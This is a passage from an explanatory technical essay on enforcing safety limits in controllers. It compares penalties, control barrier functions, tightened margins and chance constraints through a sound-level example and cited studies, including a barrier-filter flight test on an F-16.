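With a barrier penalty, a larger reward can justify a smaller safety margin, but it cannot justify crossing the limit. Ramirez and colleagues would not count the smaller margin as a loss, because they treat slack as wasted performance and describe the plan at x = 0 as overly conservative. That view is reasonable for a requirement such as a cap on the size of a neural network, which a program can count exactly, but less reasonable for a loudness limit enforced with a faulty microphone.

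### Controllers that must act when no plan passes

Control engineers often penalize violations even when they would prefer a hard constraint, because a hard constraint can become impossible to satisfy. Suppose a fault pushes the sound to 85 dB and the controller can lower it by at most 2 dB per step. Every plan leaves the sound at 83 dB or more at the next step, so none satisfies the constraint. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that in model predictive control, the optimization then has no solution, so the controller has no command to send and a separate backup controller has to take over. Disturbances, model errors and errors in estimating the present state can all cause this.

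The usual remedy is to soften the constraint. The limit becomes x ≤ 80 + ξ, where the relaxation ξ is zero or more, and the controller subtracts w·ξ from the objective. (Most authors call ξ a "slack variable", although it measures the size of the violation, not the distance left before the limit.) The optimizer never picks a larger ξ than the plan requires, so the softened constraint is equivalent to a fixed penalty. If w is above the multiplier, the controller behaves as it would under the hard constraint whenever some plan satisfies that constraint, and it can still choose a plan when none does. With c = 1 and w = 2, it lowers the sound as fast as it can, to 83, 81 and then 80 dB. With c = 4 and the same w, it would turn the sound up.

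Softening a hard constraint into a penalty can be difficult to avoid. Liebeskind and colleagues simulated a house with heating but no cooling, and when a run began with the rooms too warm, the controller could not satisfy a strict comfort limit. They therefore enforced the limit in the "hard" version of their predictive controller with a penalty weighted at 1,000.

When there are several limits, the form of the penalty also determines which ones are violated. *Efficient ADMM for Soft-Constrained Quadratic Programs via Generalized Slack Projections* (2026) notes that quadratic penalties spread small violations over many constraints, while some designs penalize only the largest violation. In those designs, once one loudspeaker is 5 dB too loud, the others can also go 5 dB over without increasing the penalty.

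### Limits, ranks and budgets for relaxations

Several recent designs limit how far the optimizer can relax a safety constraint in exchange for reward. The simplest method is to cap the relaxation. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) softens a limit on a chemical concentration but sets a maximum relaxation, which leaves a hard outer limit in place. In the sound system, a cap of 5 dB would mean that the controller is penalized for planning levels between 80 and 85 dB and may never plan to exceed 85. According to the paper, these conditions apply to predicted behavior and don't guarantee that the real plant, with its disturbances, will comply.

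Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025), in *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, rank the constraints because weights become hard to choose as the number of relaxations grows, and a bad choice could relax the wrong constraint. Their controller for automated driving keeps collision avoidance hard and relaxes only designated, lower-priority constraints. It first finds the relaxation with the lowest penalty that still avoids a collision, without considering driving performance. Then it fixes that relaxation and looks for the best driving plan within it. A larger reward for good driving therefore cannot increase the relaxation. The guarantee still depends on assumptions, including that some relaxation of the adjustable constraints is enough to avoid the collision.

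Another approach is to let the user set a discomfort budget. According to Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, the same penalty weight can produce different amounts of discomfort in different buildings and weather, so occupants can't predict their discomfort from the weight. Their controller accepts an average allowance of kelvin-hours per time step and tracks how much has been used. It widens the temperature band when some of the allowance is left over and narrows it when the allowance has been exceeded. In one simulation, with an allowance equal to an average of 0.02 degrees outside the band, the controller used 31.9 per cent less energy than the building's default controller and caused 36.2 per cent less discomfort. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, average violations stayed close to the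 budget or below it. Going slightly over budget is acceptable for comfort, but it would not be for a limit on harm.

Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, instead limit how long a soft constraint can be broken. They compute the starting states from which a vehicle is guaranteed to reach its target within that limit, without ever breaking a hard constraint, even under the worst disturbance in a given range. One of their cases is an aircraft making an emergency descent after its engine fails. A time limit of zero gives the same result as making every constraint hard. The limit counts only duration, so a slight violation uses up the allowed time as fast as a severe one. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

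### Conditions that must never be traded

A penalty is a sensible way to handle a condition that designers are willing to trade against other goals, such as a living room being one degree too cool. For a condition they never want to trade, such as protecting listeners' hearing, a fixed penalty works only if its weight exceeds the reward per decibel that any violation could bring. Designers who cannot cap the reward have to predict the highest reward per decibel that the optimizer will ever find above the limit. If they guess too low, the system may exceed the limit by as much as its amplifier allows. A high enough penalty gives the same solution as a hard constraint, which leaves no safety margin.

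Designers don't have to decide how much reward would justify a violation just because the controller must act when no plan passes. They can have the controller minimize the violation first and use reward only to choose among plans that tie, as Quan and colleagues do. They can also provide an action that always passes. An audio system whose own output is the only danger can mute itself, and in the gatekeeper workflow of Dalrymple's thesis, people can always decline to deploy a controller. Because they can decline, they have no reason to soften the safety condition when deciding whether to deploy, although a controller already in operation may still reach a state where every action violates it.

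With a logarithmic barrier, a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for reducing a safety margin that the listeners need. If the microphone can read 1 dB low, the designers have to set the hard limit at 79 dB to allow for the error.

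## How does a control barrier function limit the approach to the boundary?

A control barrier function limits how fast the system can use up its slack. Unlike logarithmic barriers and fixed penalties, it does not change the score that an optimizer gives to each level of loudness.

### Staying inside the safe set

The method applies to systems that change over time, so the example needs a rule for how the loudness x changes. Suppose the controller sets u, the rate of change in decibels per second, so that dx/dt = u. Let h be the slack, 80 − x. The safe set is then all levels where h is zero or more.

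A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as forward invariance and traces the basic test for it to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. If h is smooth and its gradient is not zero at the boundary, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. For the sound system, the volume must not be rising at 80 dB. The test imposes no condition at 79.99 dB, so a controller could wait until the last moment to slow the rise.

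In the 2000s, researchers who wanted to prove programs and machines safe used a stricter condition, dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. That is far too strong for a sound system, because once the volume had dropped to 60 dB it could never rise above 60 again. The modern condition lies between the two:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

For the sound system, it becomes u ≤ α·(80 − x). With a decay rate α of 0.5 per second, the volume may rise by up to 10 dB per second at 60 dB and by 0.5 dB per second at 79 dB. At 80 dB it may not rise at all. (The general theory allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of α·h.)

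The earliest modern control barrier functions went to infinity at the boundary, as a logarithmic barrier does. Ames and colleagues usually prefer an h that is zero there, because it is still defined outside the safe set. At 82 dB, h is −2, and the condition requires the level to fall by at least 1 dB per second. So if noise or a modelling error pushes the system over the limit, the system moves back towards the safe set.

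### How quickly the slack can disappear

The condition puts a lower bound on the slack at every later time. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt (e^(αt)·h) = e^(αt)·(dh/dt + α·h) ≥ 0.

The product never decreases, so it is always at least h(0), its value at the start. Dividing by e^(αt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt).

A system that starts with some slack therefore always keeps some, but the guaranteed minimum shrinks quickly. Suppose the sound system starts at 76 dB, with 4 dB of slack, and raises the volume as fast as the condition allows. With α = 0.5, the slack halves every 1.4 seconds. It falls to 1.5 dB after 2 seconds, 0.5 dB after 4, 0.03 dB after 10, and less than a trillionth of a decibel after a minute.

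The condition limits how fast the system approaches the boundary but adds no penalty for being near it. A system that stays at 79.99 dB all evening satisfies the condition because its slack isn't falling. The incentive c doesn't change the path of an optimizer that raises the volume whenever it can, whether a decibel is worth one point or a thousand. The optimizer ends up at the same volume as it would under the hard constraint, but takes longer to get there.

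The delay is useful if the push towards the boundary is temporary. If a loud passage lasts 2 seconds and starts at 76 dB, the level peaks at about 78.5 dB, leaving listeners 1.5 dB of slack that a hard constraint would have let the system use at once. The delay also gives people or other software time to notice the rising level and intervene. Neither benefit lasts if the reward for loudness continues all evening.

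### Changing a proposed action as little as possible

Engineers often add a control barrier function to a controller that already exists. The original controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes an action k. A filter then looks for the closest action that satisfies the condition:

minimize ½(u − k)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

For the sound system, the volume changes at the smaller of the proposed rate, k, and α·(80 − x), where x is the current volume in dB. If α is 0.5 per second and the volume is 79 dB, a proposed increase of 0.3 dB per second passes unchanged, while a proposed increase of 3 dB per second is reduced to 0.5 dB per second.

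The same calculation works for the wide class of machines whose motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, where x is the whole state of the machine and u can be a list of several actions. Even if f and g are complicated, the condition is linear in u at any given state. The filter must therefore minimize a squared distance subject to linear conditions. This is called a quadratic program, and computers can usually solve one at every control step.

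With several actions, the filter spreads the correction among them. Suppose the loudness is the sum of a master level and a bass boost, both in decibels. The total is now 76 dB, where the condition allows a rise of 2 dB per second. The original controller proposes to raise the master level by 3 dB per second and the bass by 1. The closest permitted pair is 2 and 0, so the filter takes 1 dB per second off each.

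The main theorem in Ames and colleagues' survey requires that some available action satisfy the condition at every state and that the gradient of h be nonzero on the boundary. Any controller that always satisfies the condition, and whose actions vary smoothly enough with the state, then keeps the safe set forward invariant. For a real machine, most of the effort in verification goes into showing that an action satisfying the condition always exists. Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, the condition can be satisfied with some increasing function of h, though a particular choice of α can still be too strict.

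At each moment, the filter makes the smallest correction needed then, even if a slightly larger one would avoid a sharp correction later. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) describes these actions as "pointwise" optimal, or myopic.

Systems with inertia need an extra step. A digital volume control can stop at once, but if a heavy motor turned the knob, the controller would set the acceleration of the loudness and could not change its speed v immediately. The usual remedy, a higher-order control barrier function, applies the same idea twice. Engineers define a second function, ψ = dh/dt + α·h, which is positive as long as the slack is falling slowly enough. They then limit how fast ψ may fall. With both decay rates at 0.5, the condition on the acceleration u works out as

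u ≤ 0.25·(80 − x) − v.

At 70 dB and rising by 3 dB per second, the motor must already be slowing down, although 10 dB of slack remains. The guarantee now covers fewer starting states, because both h and ψ must be zero or more. A system at 76 dB that is rising by 4 dB per second is within the limit, but ψ is −2, so the theorem no longer guarantees that it will stay there.

### Controllers that act in steps

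Many controllers choose an action, wait a fixed time and choose again. For them the condition becomes

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now), with γ greater than 0 and at most 1.

The decay rate γ is the largest share of the remaining slack that the system may use in one step. With γ = 0.25 and 4 dB of slack, at least 3 dB must remain after the first step and 2.25 dB after the second. After n steps, at least (1 − γ)ⁿ of the original slack is left.

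If γ is 1, the condition is h(next) ≥ 0, which is the plain hard constraint and lets the system use all of its slack in a single step. Designers can start with this constraint and reduce γ to slow the approach to the boundary.

The effect of γ depends on the length of the time step. A γ of 0.1 lets the slack shrink by up to 41 per cent in one second if the controller acts five times a second, and by up to 65 per cent if it acts ten times. Designers who use a faster processor to run the controller more often, but keep the old γ, therefore allow a faster approach to the boundary.

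### When something else moves the system

So far, only the controller has changed the volume. Suppose that the level also drifts by itself, perhaps because the amplifier is warming up or the recording is getting louder. Then dx/dt = u + w, where the drift w is at most d decibels per second in either direction. If the controller ignores the drift and satisfies u ≤ α·h, the slack obeys only

dh/dt ≥ −α·h − d.

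Adding d/α to h turns this into a familiar form:

d/dt (h + d/α) ≥ −α·(h + d/α).

By the same argument as before, h + d/α never becomes negative if it starts at zero or more. So h can fall no lower than −d/α, which means the level can exceed the limit by up to d/α. With α = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the maximum overshoot is 1 dB, and a persistent optimizer with a steady upward drift will reach it. At 81 dB, the condition makes the controller lower the volume by 0.5 dB per second, which exactly cancels the drift.

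Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) prove a more general version in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. Under a sufficiently small disturbance, the state converges to an enlarged safe set, and the enlargement grows with the bound on the disturbance.

Designers who know d can remove the overshoot by requiring u ≤ α·h − d. This keeps dh/dt ≥ −α·h even under the worst drift, so the level stays at or below 80 dB. Without drift, a persistent optimizer stops at a slack of d/α, where the permitted rise is zero. The robust version thus leaves a margin that the ordinary version lacks. The table shows where the level settles with α = 0.5 and d = 0.5.

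| Drift | Ordinary condition | Robust condition |
|---|---|---|
| Up by 0.5 dB per second | 81 dB | 80 dB |
| None | 80 dB | 79 dB |
| Down by 0.5 dB per second | 79 dB | 78 dB |

The robust condition is the same as u ≤ α·(79 − x), which is the ordinary condition with the limit lowered from 80 to 79 dB. Its standing margin therefore comes from the lower limit, which the system approaches gradually.

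A smaller α slows the approach, but it also weakens the correction once the level is too high, so the possible overshoot grows. The next table uses the ordinary condition, a starting level of 76 dB, and a drift bound of 0.5 dB per second.

| α (per second) | Slack left after 10 seconds without drift | Largest overshoot with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 dB | 5 dB |
| 0.5 | 0.03 dB | 1 dB |
| 2 | almost none | 0.25 dB |

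A designer who picks α = 0.1 out of caution could thus expose the listeners to 85 dB. The same conflict arises for controllers that act in steps. If a disturbance can take away D decibels of slack per step, the possible overshoot is D/γ, which is smallest for the plain hard constraint. (That is because a hard constraint requires a full return to the safe set within one step, which may be more than the machine can do.)

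One solution is to use different rates inside and outside the safe set. The general theory only requires an increasing function that is zero at the boundary, so designers can choose 0.1·h inside and 2·h outside. The controller then approaches the limit slowly, and the overshoot is at most 0.25 dB.

A very large α also causes trouble if the controller holds each command until its next update, a situation that Garg and colleagues include among the method's practical challenges. Suppose that α is 0.5 and the controller updates only every 3 seconds. With 4 dB of slack, the condition allows a rise of 2 dB per second. Holding that rate for 3 seconds adds 6 dB, which takes the level to 82 dB, above the limit. To prevent this overshoot in the sound system, α must be no more than 1 divided by the time between updates.

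Changing α does not correct for a faulty microphone. A persistent optimizer still approaches whatever sound level the controller measures as 80 dB, and a larger α lets it approach faster.

### Letting the decay rate vary

A fixed α can be too strict in one situation and too loose in another. In an optimal-decay control barrier function, the filter chooses the decay rate together with the action. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, multiply α·h by a factor ω and solve

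minimize ½(u − k)² + ½p·(ω − 1)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −ω·α·h and ω ≥ 1.

The preferred multiplier on the decay rate can be a value other than 1. The weight p sets the penalty for a faster decay. With a slack of 4 dB, α = 0.5 and p = 4, an ordinary filter would limit a proposed volume increase of 10 dB per second to 2 dB per second. The optimal-decay filter triples the decay rate and allows 6 dB per second. If the proposal is 20 dB per second, the optimal-decay filter allows 11.

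A stronger proposal now gets a faster approach, the same kind of tradeoff that fixed penalties allow. But no proposal can exceed the limit itself. At the boundary h is zero, so ω·α·h is zero for any ω, and the volume still may not rise. Ong and colleagues use this to prove that the safe set remains forward invariant.

Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, point out that optimal-decay methods loosen the condition only when it becomes too tight. In a rate-tunable function, the decay parameters instead change over time according to their own rule, which can make the controller more cautious as well as less. Designers can choose almost any rule, and the method adjusts it so that, where possible, some action still satisfies all the barrier conditions together. In one application, a robot moves among others that may not cooperate. It calculates a trust factor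 for each neighbour from how easily it can currently satisfy the condition for avoiding that neighbour, then uses this factor to update the decay rate.

A varying rate can create a permanent margin. The lower bound on the slack becomes h(0)·e^(−A), where A is the total of α over time, so some slack always remains if A is finite. For example, if α starts at 0.5 per second and shrinks by a factor of e every 2 seconds, A is 1, and a system that starts with 4 dB of slack always keeps at least about 1.5 dB. But this margin is guaranteed only if there is no drift. Once α is close to zero, the ordinary condition hardly corrects the volume, and a steady drift could carry the level far above 80 dB.

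### Passing an obstacle and stopping at one

Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, tested what the condition adds to a controller that plans ahead. They simulated a double integrator, which is a point robot that moves in a plane and sets its own acceleration. The robot had to travel from (−5, −5) to (0, 0) past a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 metres. They compared two predictive controllers that differed only in their safety constraint. One had a distance constraint, which only required every planned position to be outside the obstacle. The other had a barrier condition, with h equal to the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius.

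| Constraint | Steps planned ahead | Closest distance to the obstacle (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, γ = 0.1 | 5 | 1.483 | 7.620 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.2 | 5 | 0.791 | 7.464 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.3 | 5 | 0.441 | 8.314 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.4 | 5 | 0.288 | 8.292 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 0.110 | 8.813 |
| Distance | 5 | no solution | – |
| Distance | 7 | 0.000 | 9.102 |
| Distance | 15 | 0.000 | 8.537 |
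| Distance | 30 | 0.000 | 8.528 |

With distance constraints, the robot touched the edge of the obstacle in every run that it completed. Planning further ahead did not prevent this. With 30 planned steps, which covered 6 seconds, the controller used the longer horizon to find a route along the edge with a lower objective value. In a separate comparison with eight planned steps, the barrier controller with γ = 1 took almost the same route as the distance controller, as the formula predicts.

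The barrier controllers kept the robot away from the obstacle, and a smaller γ kept it farther away. At the start, h is about 14.3. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the robot needs at least 5.2 seconds to bring h below 1 when γ = 0.1, but only 0.8 seconds when γ = 0.5. A robot with a small γ therefore has to start turning early, and it passes the obstacle before the condition would allow it to get close.

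In this test, the extra distance did not require more control effort (the sum of squared accelerations over the trip). All but one of the barrier runs used less than any of the distance runs. That measure does not include trip time, and the test used one obstacle in one position. Zeng and colleagues also gave the distance controller no buffer. Adding half a metre to the radius in the distance constraint would have kept half a metre of clearance, so the comparison supports barrier conditions over a distance constraint without a buffer but does not show how they compare with one that has a buffer.

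The barrier condition worked better when the robot planned more steps ahead. With γ = 0.4 and only one planned step, the robot didn't turn until it was close to the obstacle, and it failed to reach its target in the simulated time. With eight steps, it turned earlier and reached its target.

The same paper simulates a car race. The controlled car aims for 0.6 metres per second, and two cars ahead of it travel at 0.2 metres per second, one on each side of the centre line. A barrier condition surrounds each rival with a rounded box. The controller, which plans twelve steps ahead and was given the rivals' exact positions, overtook one car on the right and the other on the left. The race shows that the method can handle moving obstacles, but Zeng and colleagues did not repeat it with distance constraints, so it does not show how much slack the method adds.

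The robot's target was beyond the obstacle, so the robot was pulled towards the boundary only until it had passed the obstacle. A follow-up, *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Zeng, Li and Sreenath, 2021), tested a system that approaches a boundary and stays there. It simulated an object moving along a line, starting 2 metres from a limit and already accelerating towards it, with γ set to 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The controller sets the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes, ten times a second.

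A smaller γ again made h fall more slowly. But by about 8 seconds, h was very close to zero in the runs with γ at 0.15 and 0.20, and the remaining differences between those runs were numerical errors. This matches the formula's prediction that after 80 steps, a γ of 0.20 allows the 2 metres of slack to shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Even a γ of 0.05 allows it to shrink to about 3 centimetres.

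With γ = 0.05, the two older barrier controllers in the test found no permitted plan even at the first step. The new controller found one because it can relax the decay rate. It multiplies the required slack, (1 − γ)·h(now), by a factor it chooses, and incurs a penalty for moving that factor away from 1. At a factor of zero, only the plain hard constraint is left. Zeng and colleagues warn that if the penalty is too small, the controller could relax the condition so far that it loses its effect.

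### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a control barrier function filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). A human pilot flew the jet through fourteen scenarios over five flights, and in many of them tried to break its limits. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had used control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

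Guardrails does not solve a quadratic program. It has a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and it constantly simulates what would happen if the jet began that turn now. Its h is the smallest slack along the simulated escape, with a further check that the jet completes the turn. This accounts for the jet's momentum, since h reaches zero while there is still just enough room to turn away. The filter then blends two commands:

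command = (1 − share)·pilot + share·backup, where share = e^(−β·h).

The positive number β sets how close the jet must get to a limit before the backup has much influence. Far from every limit, the backup's share of control is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At h = 0, the share is 1 and the backup has full control.

If a pilot keeps pushing toward the boundary, blending brings the system to rest at a different point than a quadratic program would. In the sound system, suppose the user tries to raise the volume by 2 dB per second, the backup lowers it by 1 dB per second, and β is 0.5 per decibel. The two cancel when the backup's share is two thirds, at a slack of 0.8 dB. If the user pushes for 10 dB per second, the slack shrinks to 0.2 dB. So blending can leave a standing margin that shrinks as the user pushes harder, much as with a logarithmic barrier. If the backup only held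 the volume steady, the slack would go to zero.

In the altitude test, the jet had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor, but the jet stayed within both limits. Singletary and colleagues plot its closest approaches but do not give them in feet. They report that the backup's share stayed below 1 throughout, which by the blending formula means the calculated slack never reached zero.

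In another test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a virtual boundary around restricted airspace. Guardrails banked the jet until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot kept trying to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but by then the backup's share was close to 1 and the jet held its course. Later tests, one of which lasted ten minutes, combined the geofence with the altitude floor and with a limit on g-force. Guardrails kept the jet out of the restricted airspace and above the floor each time.

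The jet exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The designers had capped the command at 4 g instead of using a barrier function for these limits, because in their model the actual force never overshoots the command. The real actuators were more complicated than the model, so the force overshot. Singletary and colleagues suggest either adding a margin to the cap or treating the limit as a barrier problem with a better actuator model.

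The barrier-based limits also relied on a simplified model that treats the jet as a point mass and ignores wind. The limits still held, possibly because the filter was cautious. Singletary and colleagues observed that it began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed gently as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A more aggressive blend would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the boundary.

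A test pilot pushing against a limit for a few minutes is a reasonable stand-in for a persistent optimizer, though a pilot doesn't search for weaknesses in the filter's model as systematically as a learning program might. The next tests on this jet, run by the Air Force Test Pilot School in April 2026, moved closer to that case by adding a third-party autonomous agent. They also tested enhanced safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Aerospace Testing International, which covered the campaign, does not report whether those rules use control barrier functions.

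## How is the margin of a tightened constraint calculated, and what does it cost?

The engineers who tested the fighter jet suggested adding a margin to its g-force cap, which would make the cap a tightened constraint. In the sound system, a margin of m decibels changes the condition from x ≤ 80 to x ≤ 80 − m. The condition is still pass-fail, so an optimizer rewarded for loudness settles exactly on the new limit. The margin doesn't depend on the incentive c or on how the designers write the limit, as a logarithmic barrier's does.

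Chemical engineers call such a margin a back-off. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, a chemical plant's most profitable steady state generally lies where several constraints meet, and disturbances would keep pushing a plant running there over its limits. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) defines the back-off as the distance between the plant's actual steady operating point and the point that would be best without disturbances.

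### The price of a decibel

Let V(L) be the best reward available when the limit is L. The multiplier λ is the slope of V, so moving the limit inward by a small margin m costs about

V(80) − V(80 − m) ≈ λ·m.

*Stellarator Optimization with Constraints* (2024), which applies the same mathematics to the design of fusion devices, calls the multiplier the "marginal cost" of enforcing a constraint. For the sound system, λ equals c and the formula is exact. A 3 dB margin reduces the score by 3 points when c is 1 and by 3,000 points when c is 1,000. With a logarithmic barrier, the system would lose μ points in both cases, but the margin would shrink as c increased.

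When the reward is nonlinear, the formula gives only an estimate. If the reward is −½(x − 90)², the multiplier at 80 dB is 10, so the estimated loss from a 2 dB margin is 20 points. The actual loss is 22, because the reward falls from −50 to −72. In a convex problem the estimate is never too high, since each further decibel of margin reduces the reward by at least as much as the one before. If the reward peaks at 70 dB, the multiplier is zero and moving the limit from 80 to 77 dB loses no reward.

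Besides reducing reward, margins can make constraints impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the music must also stay above 70 dB so that people can hear it. A 5 dB margin on both limits leaves only one permitted level, and a 6 dB margin leaves none. For a machine in motion, larger margins can also shrink the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the controller can bring the machine to its target. To enlarge that region, *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) minimizes the tightening before the controller goes into use.

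Some limits need no margin. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* tightens the limits on the plant's state but not those on the controller's commands, because command limits usually describe what the actuators can physically do. For example, an amplifier with a maximum output of 120 dB cannot exceed that level.

### Planning for the worst case

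The simplest way to size a margin is to add up the largest possible errors. If the microphone may read up to 1 dB low and the room may be up to 1.5 dB louder than the model predicts, a margin of 2.5 dB covers every combination.

Setting the margin is harder for a predictive controller, because errors accumulate over the length of its plan. If an unpredictable drift can move the level by up to 0.5 dB per step, then without correction the level could be 10 dB above the plan after 20 steps, and a margin that large would sacrifice a lot of performance. But the controller corrects part of the error at every step. Tube predictive control takes those corrections into account when it sets the margin, so the margin can be smaller.

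The controller first plans a nominal path, as if there were no disturbances. A feedback rule pushes the real system back towards this path. The designers use the feedback rule and the largest possible disturbance to calculate how far the system could be from the nominal path at each future step. These distances form a tube around the path. The controller moves every limit inward by the tube's width on that side and requires the nominal path to stay within the tightened limits. The real path stays in the tube, so it stays within the original limits.

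Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, built such a controller for a small robot that balances on two wheels. The disturbance was an error of up to 0.075 volts in the motor command, which could range up to 2.2 volts in either direction. The size of the tube i steps ahead, δ(i), follows the rule

δ(i+1) = 0.815·δ(i) + δ(1), with δ(0) = 0.

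Feedback reduces the bound on the old error to 81.5 per cent of its previous size, and the next disturbance adds up to δ(1). In multiples of δ(1), the tube therefore grows from 1 to 1.815, then to 2.48 and 3.02. After i steps its size is

δ(i) = δ(1)·(1 − 0.815ⁱ)/(1 − 0.815).

As i increases, 0.815ⁱ goes to zero and the size approaches δ(1)/0.185, or about 5.4 times its value at the first step. It reaches 5.3 times that value by the end of the robot's 20-step plan. Without feedback, errors that just added up would reach 20 times that value by then and keep growing.

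With the same rule and a drift of 0.5 dB per step, the sound system's limit would be 79.5 dB one step ahead, 79.1 dB two steps ahead and 77.3 dB at the end of the plan. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes this growing tube as one of the two most widely used designs. The other has a constant width, equal to the width that the growing tube approaches.

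In Fici and colleagues' design, each new plan starts from the measured state, where the error is zero. A sound system that can change its volume freely would therefore always target 79.5 dB at the next step, and the drift would leave the actual level between 79 and 80 dB. With a constant-width tube, the nominal level would instead settle at 77.3 dB.

Fici and colleagues compared their controller with a predictive controller without tightening and with a simple feedback rule that does not plan ahead. In simulations from 5,000 random starting states, all three controllers brought the robot back to balance from the same 58.48 per cent, so tightening did not reduce this share. However, both predictive controllers could relax their limits on speed and tilt at a penalty, so the test doesn't show how many of these states tightening would have ruled out if the limits had been strict.

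### A robust controller against a softened one

A tube that designers calculate in advance must suit every plan the controller might make, so it is often wider than a particular plan needs. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025) lets the controller choose the nominal path, the feedback rule and the tube together each time it plans. The margin for each limit at each future step is the sum of the worst effects that all earlier disturbances could still have after feedback.

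The method also allows for errors in the model. The controller approximates a curved response with a straight line near the nominal path, and the bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the distance from that path. A tube twice as wide therefore needs four times the allowance for this error. This favors plans and feedback rules that keep the tube narrow.

Leeman and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated rocket that had to land upright by steering its thrust. The model had 17 state variables, and the controller made a new 15-step plan every 50 milliseconds. They compared this controller with a softened one that had the same model, limits and objective but penalized violations instead of tightening the limits.

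The robust controller landed the rocket without breaking any limit, while the softened one significantly violated safety-critical limits and produced large oscillations. Leeman and colleagues also report that the robust controller ran close to its limits, so its margins were not large. They plot the velocity and rotation of both rockets but don't report how many violations occurred or how much slack remained.

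In the rocket test, Leeman and colleagues left out the method's allowance for curvature and its conditions on the end of each plan, to avoid designing parts of the controller specifically for the rocket. This relaxes some of the theoretical guarantees. The result is good evidence against relying on a penalty alone when disturbances are large, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tightening, because the softened controller had neither a margin nor a plan for feedback. A softened controller with its limits moved inward by a fixed amount might have done better.

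### Accepting a small probability of violation

Some errors have no largest possible value, or have one so rare that covering it would cost too much. Designers can then use a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a violation at some small number ε. Suppose that the true loudness is x + e, where the error e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The sound is too loud when e is greater than 80 − x, so the chance constraint is equivalent to

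x ≤ 80 − z·σ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability ε. This is a tightened constraint with a margin of z·σ. The table gives the margin for σ = 1 dB.

| Permitted probability of violation | Margin for a normal error | Margin for any error distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 dB | 4.4 dB |
| 1% | 2.3 dB | 9.9 dB |
| 0.1% | 3.1 dB | 31.6 dB |
| 0.01% | 3.7 dB | 100 dB |

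If the error is normally distributed, reducing the permitted probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the threshold in Dalrymple's sample specification, adds only 1.4 dB to the margin. But designers rarely have enough data to know how the rarest errors are distributed, and a loose microphone cable can cause an error that a bell curve fitted to ordinary noise would not predict.

The last column avoids this assumption by using the Cantelli-Chebyshev inequality, which gives a margin of σ·√((1 − ε)/ε) and holds for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. At 0.01 per cent the limit would be −20 dB, which is silence. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) notes that this formula is known to produce policies that operate far from the boundary, and multiplies the margin by a tuned factor between 0 and 1. With a factor below 1,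 the inequality no longer guarantees the stated probability, so designers must check the result another way.

The margin also depends on the period that the probability covers. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of a violation at each of 100 steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent. To keep the total chance at 1 per cent, designers can allow 0.01 per cent per step, which raises the margin from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations.

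Both formulas are proportional to σ, so halving the error halves the margin and its cost. Improving the control system can therefore be more profitable than accepting more risk. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, recommends setting a plant's production rate at its bottleneck, because the controller can then hold the limiting quantity tightly with minimal back-off. If the bottleneck moves, for example from a feed valve to a compressor, simple switching logic can move the point of control too.

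A chance constraint can also slow the progress of a controller that is still learning its model. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) simulates a batch chemical process whose controller updates its model after each batch. In 20 simulations with a 95 per cent chance constraint, the controller never broke a limit in the first batch. Its performance improved more slowly than without the constraint, but its violations were 10 to 100 times smaller.

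### Margins from recorded errors

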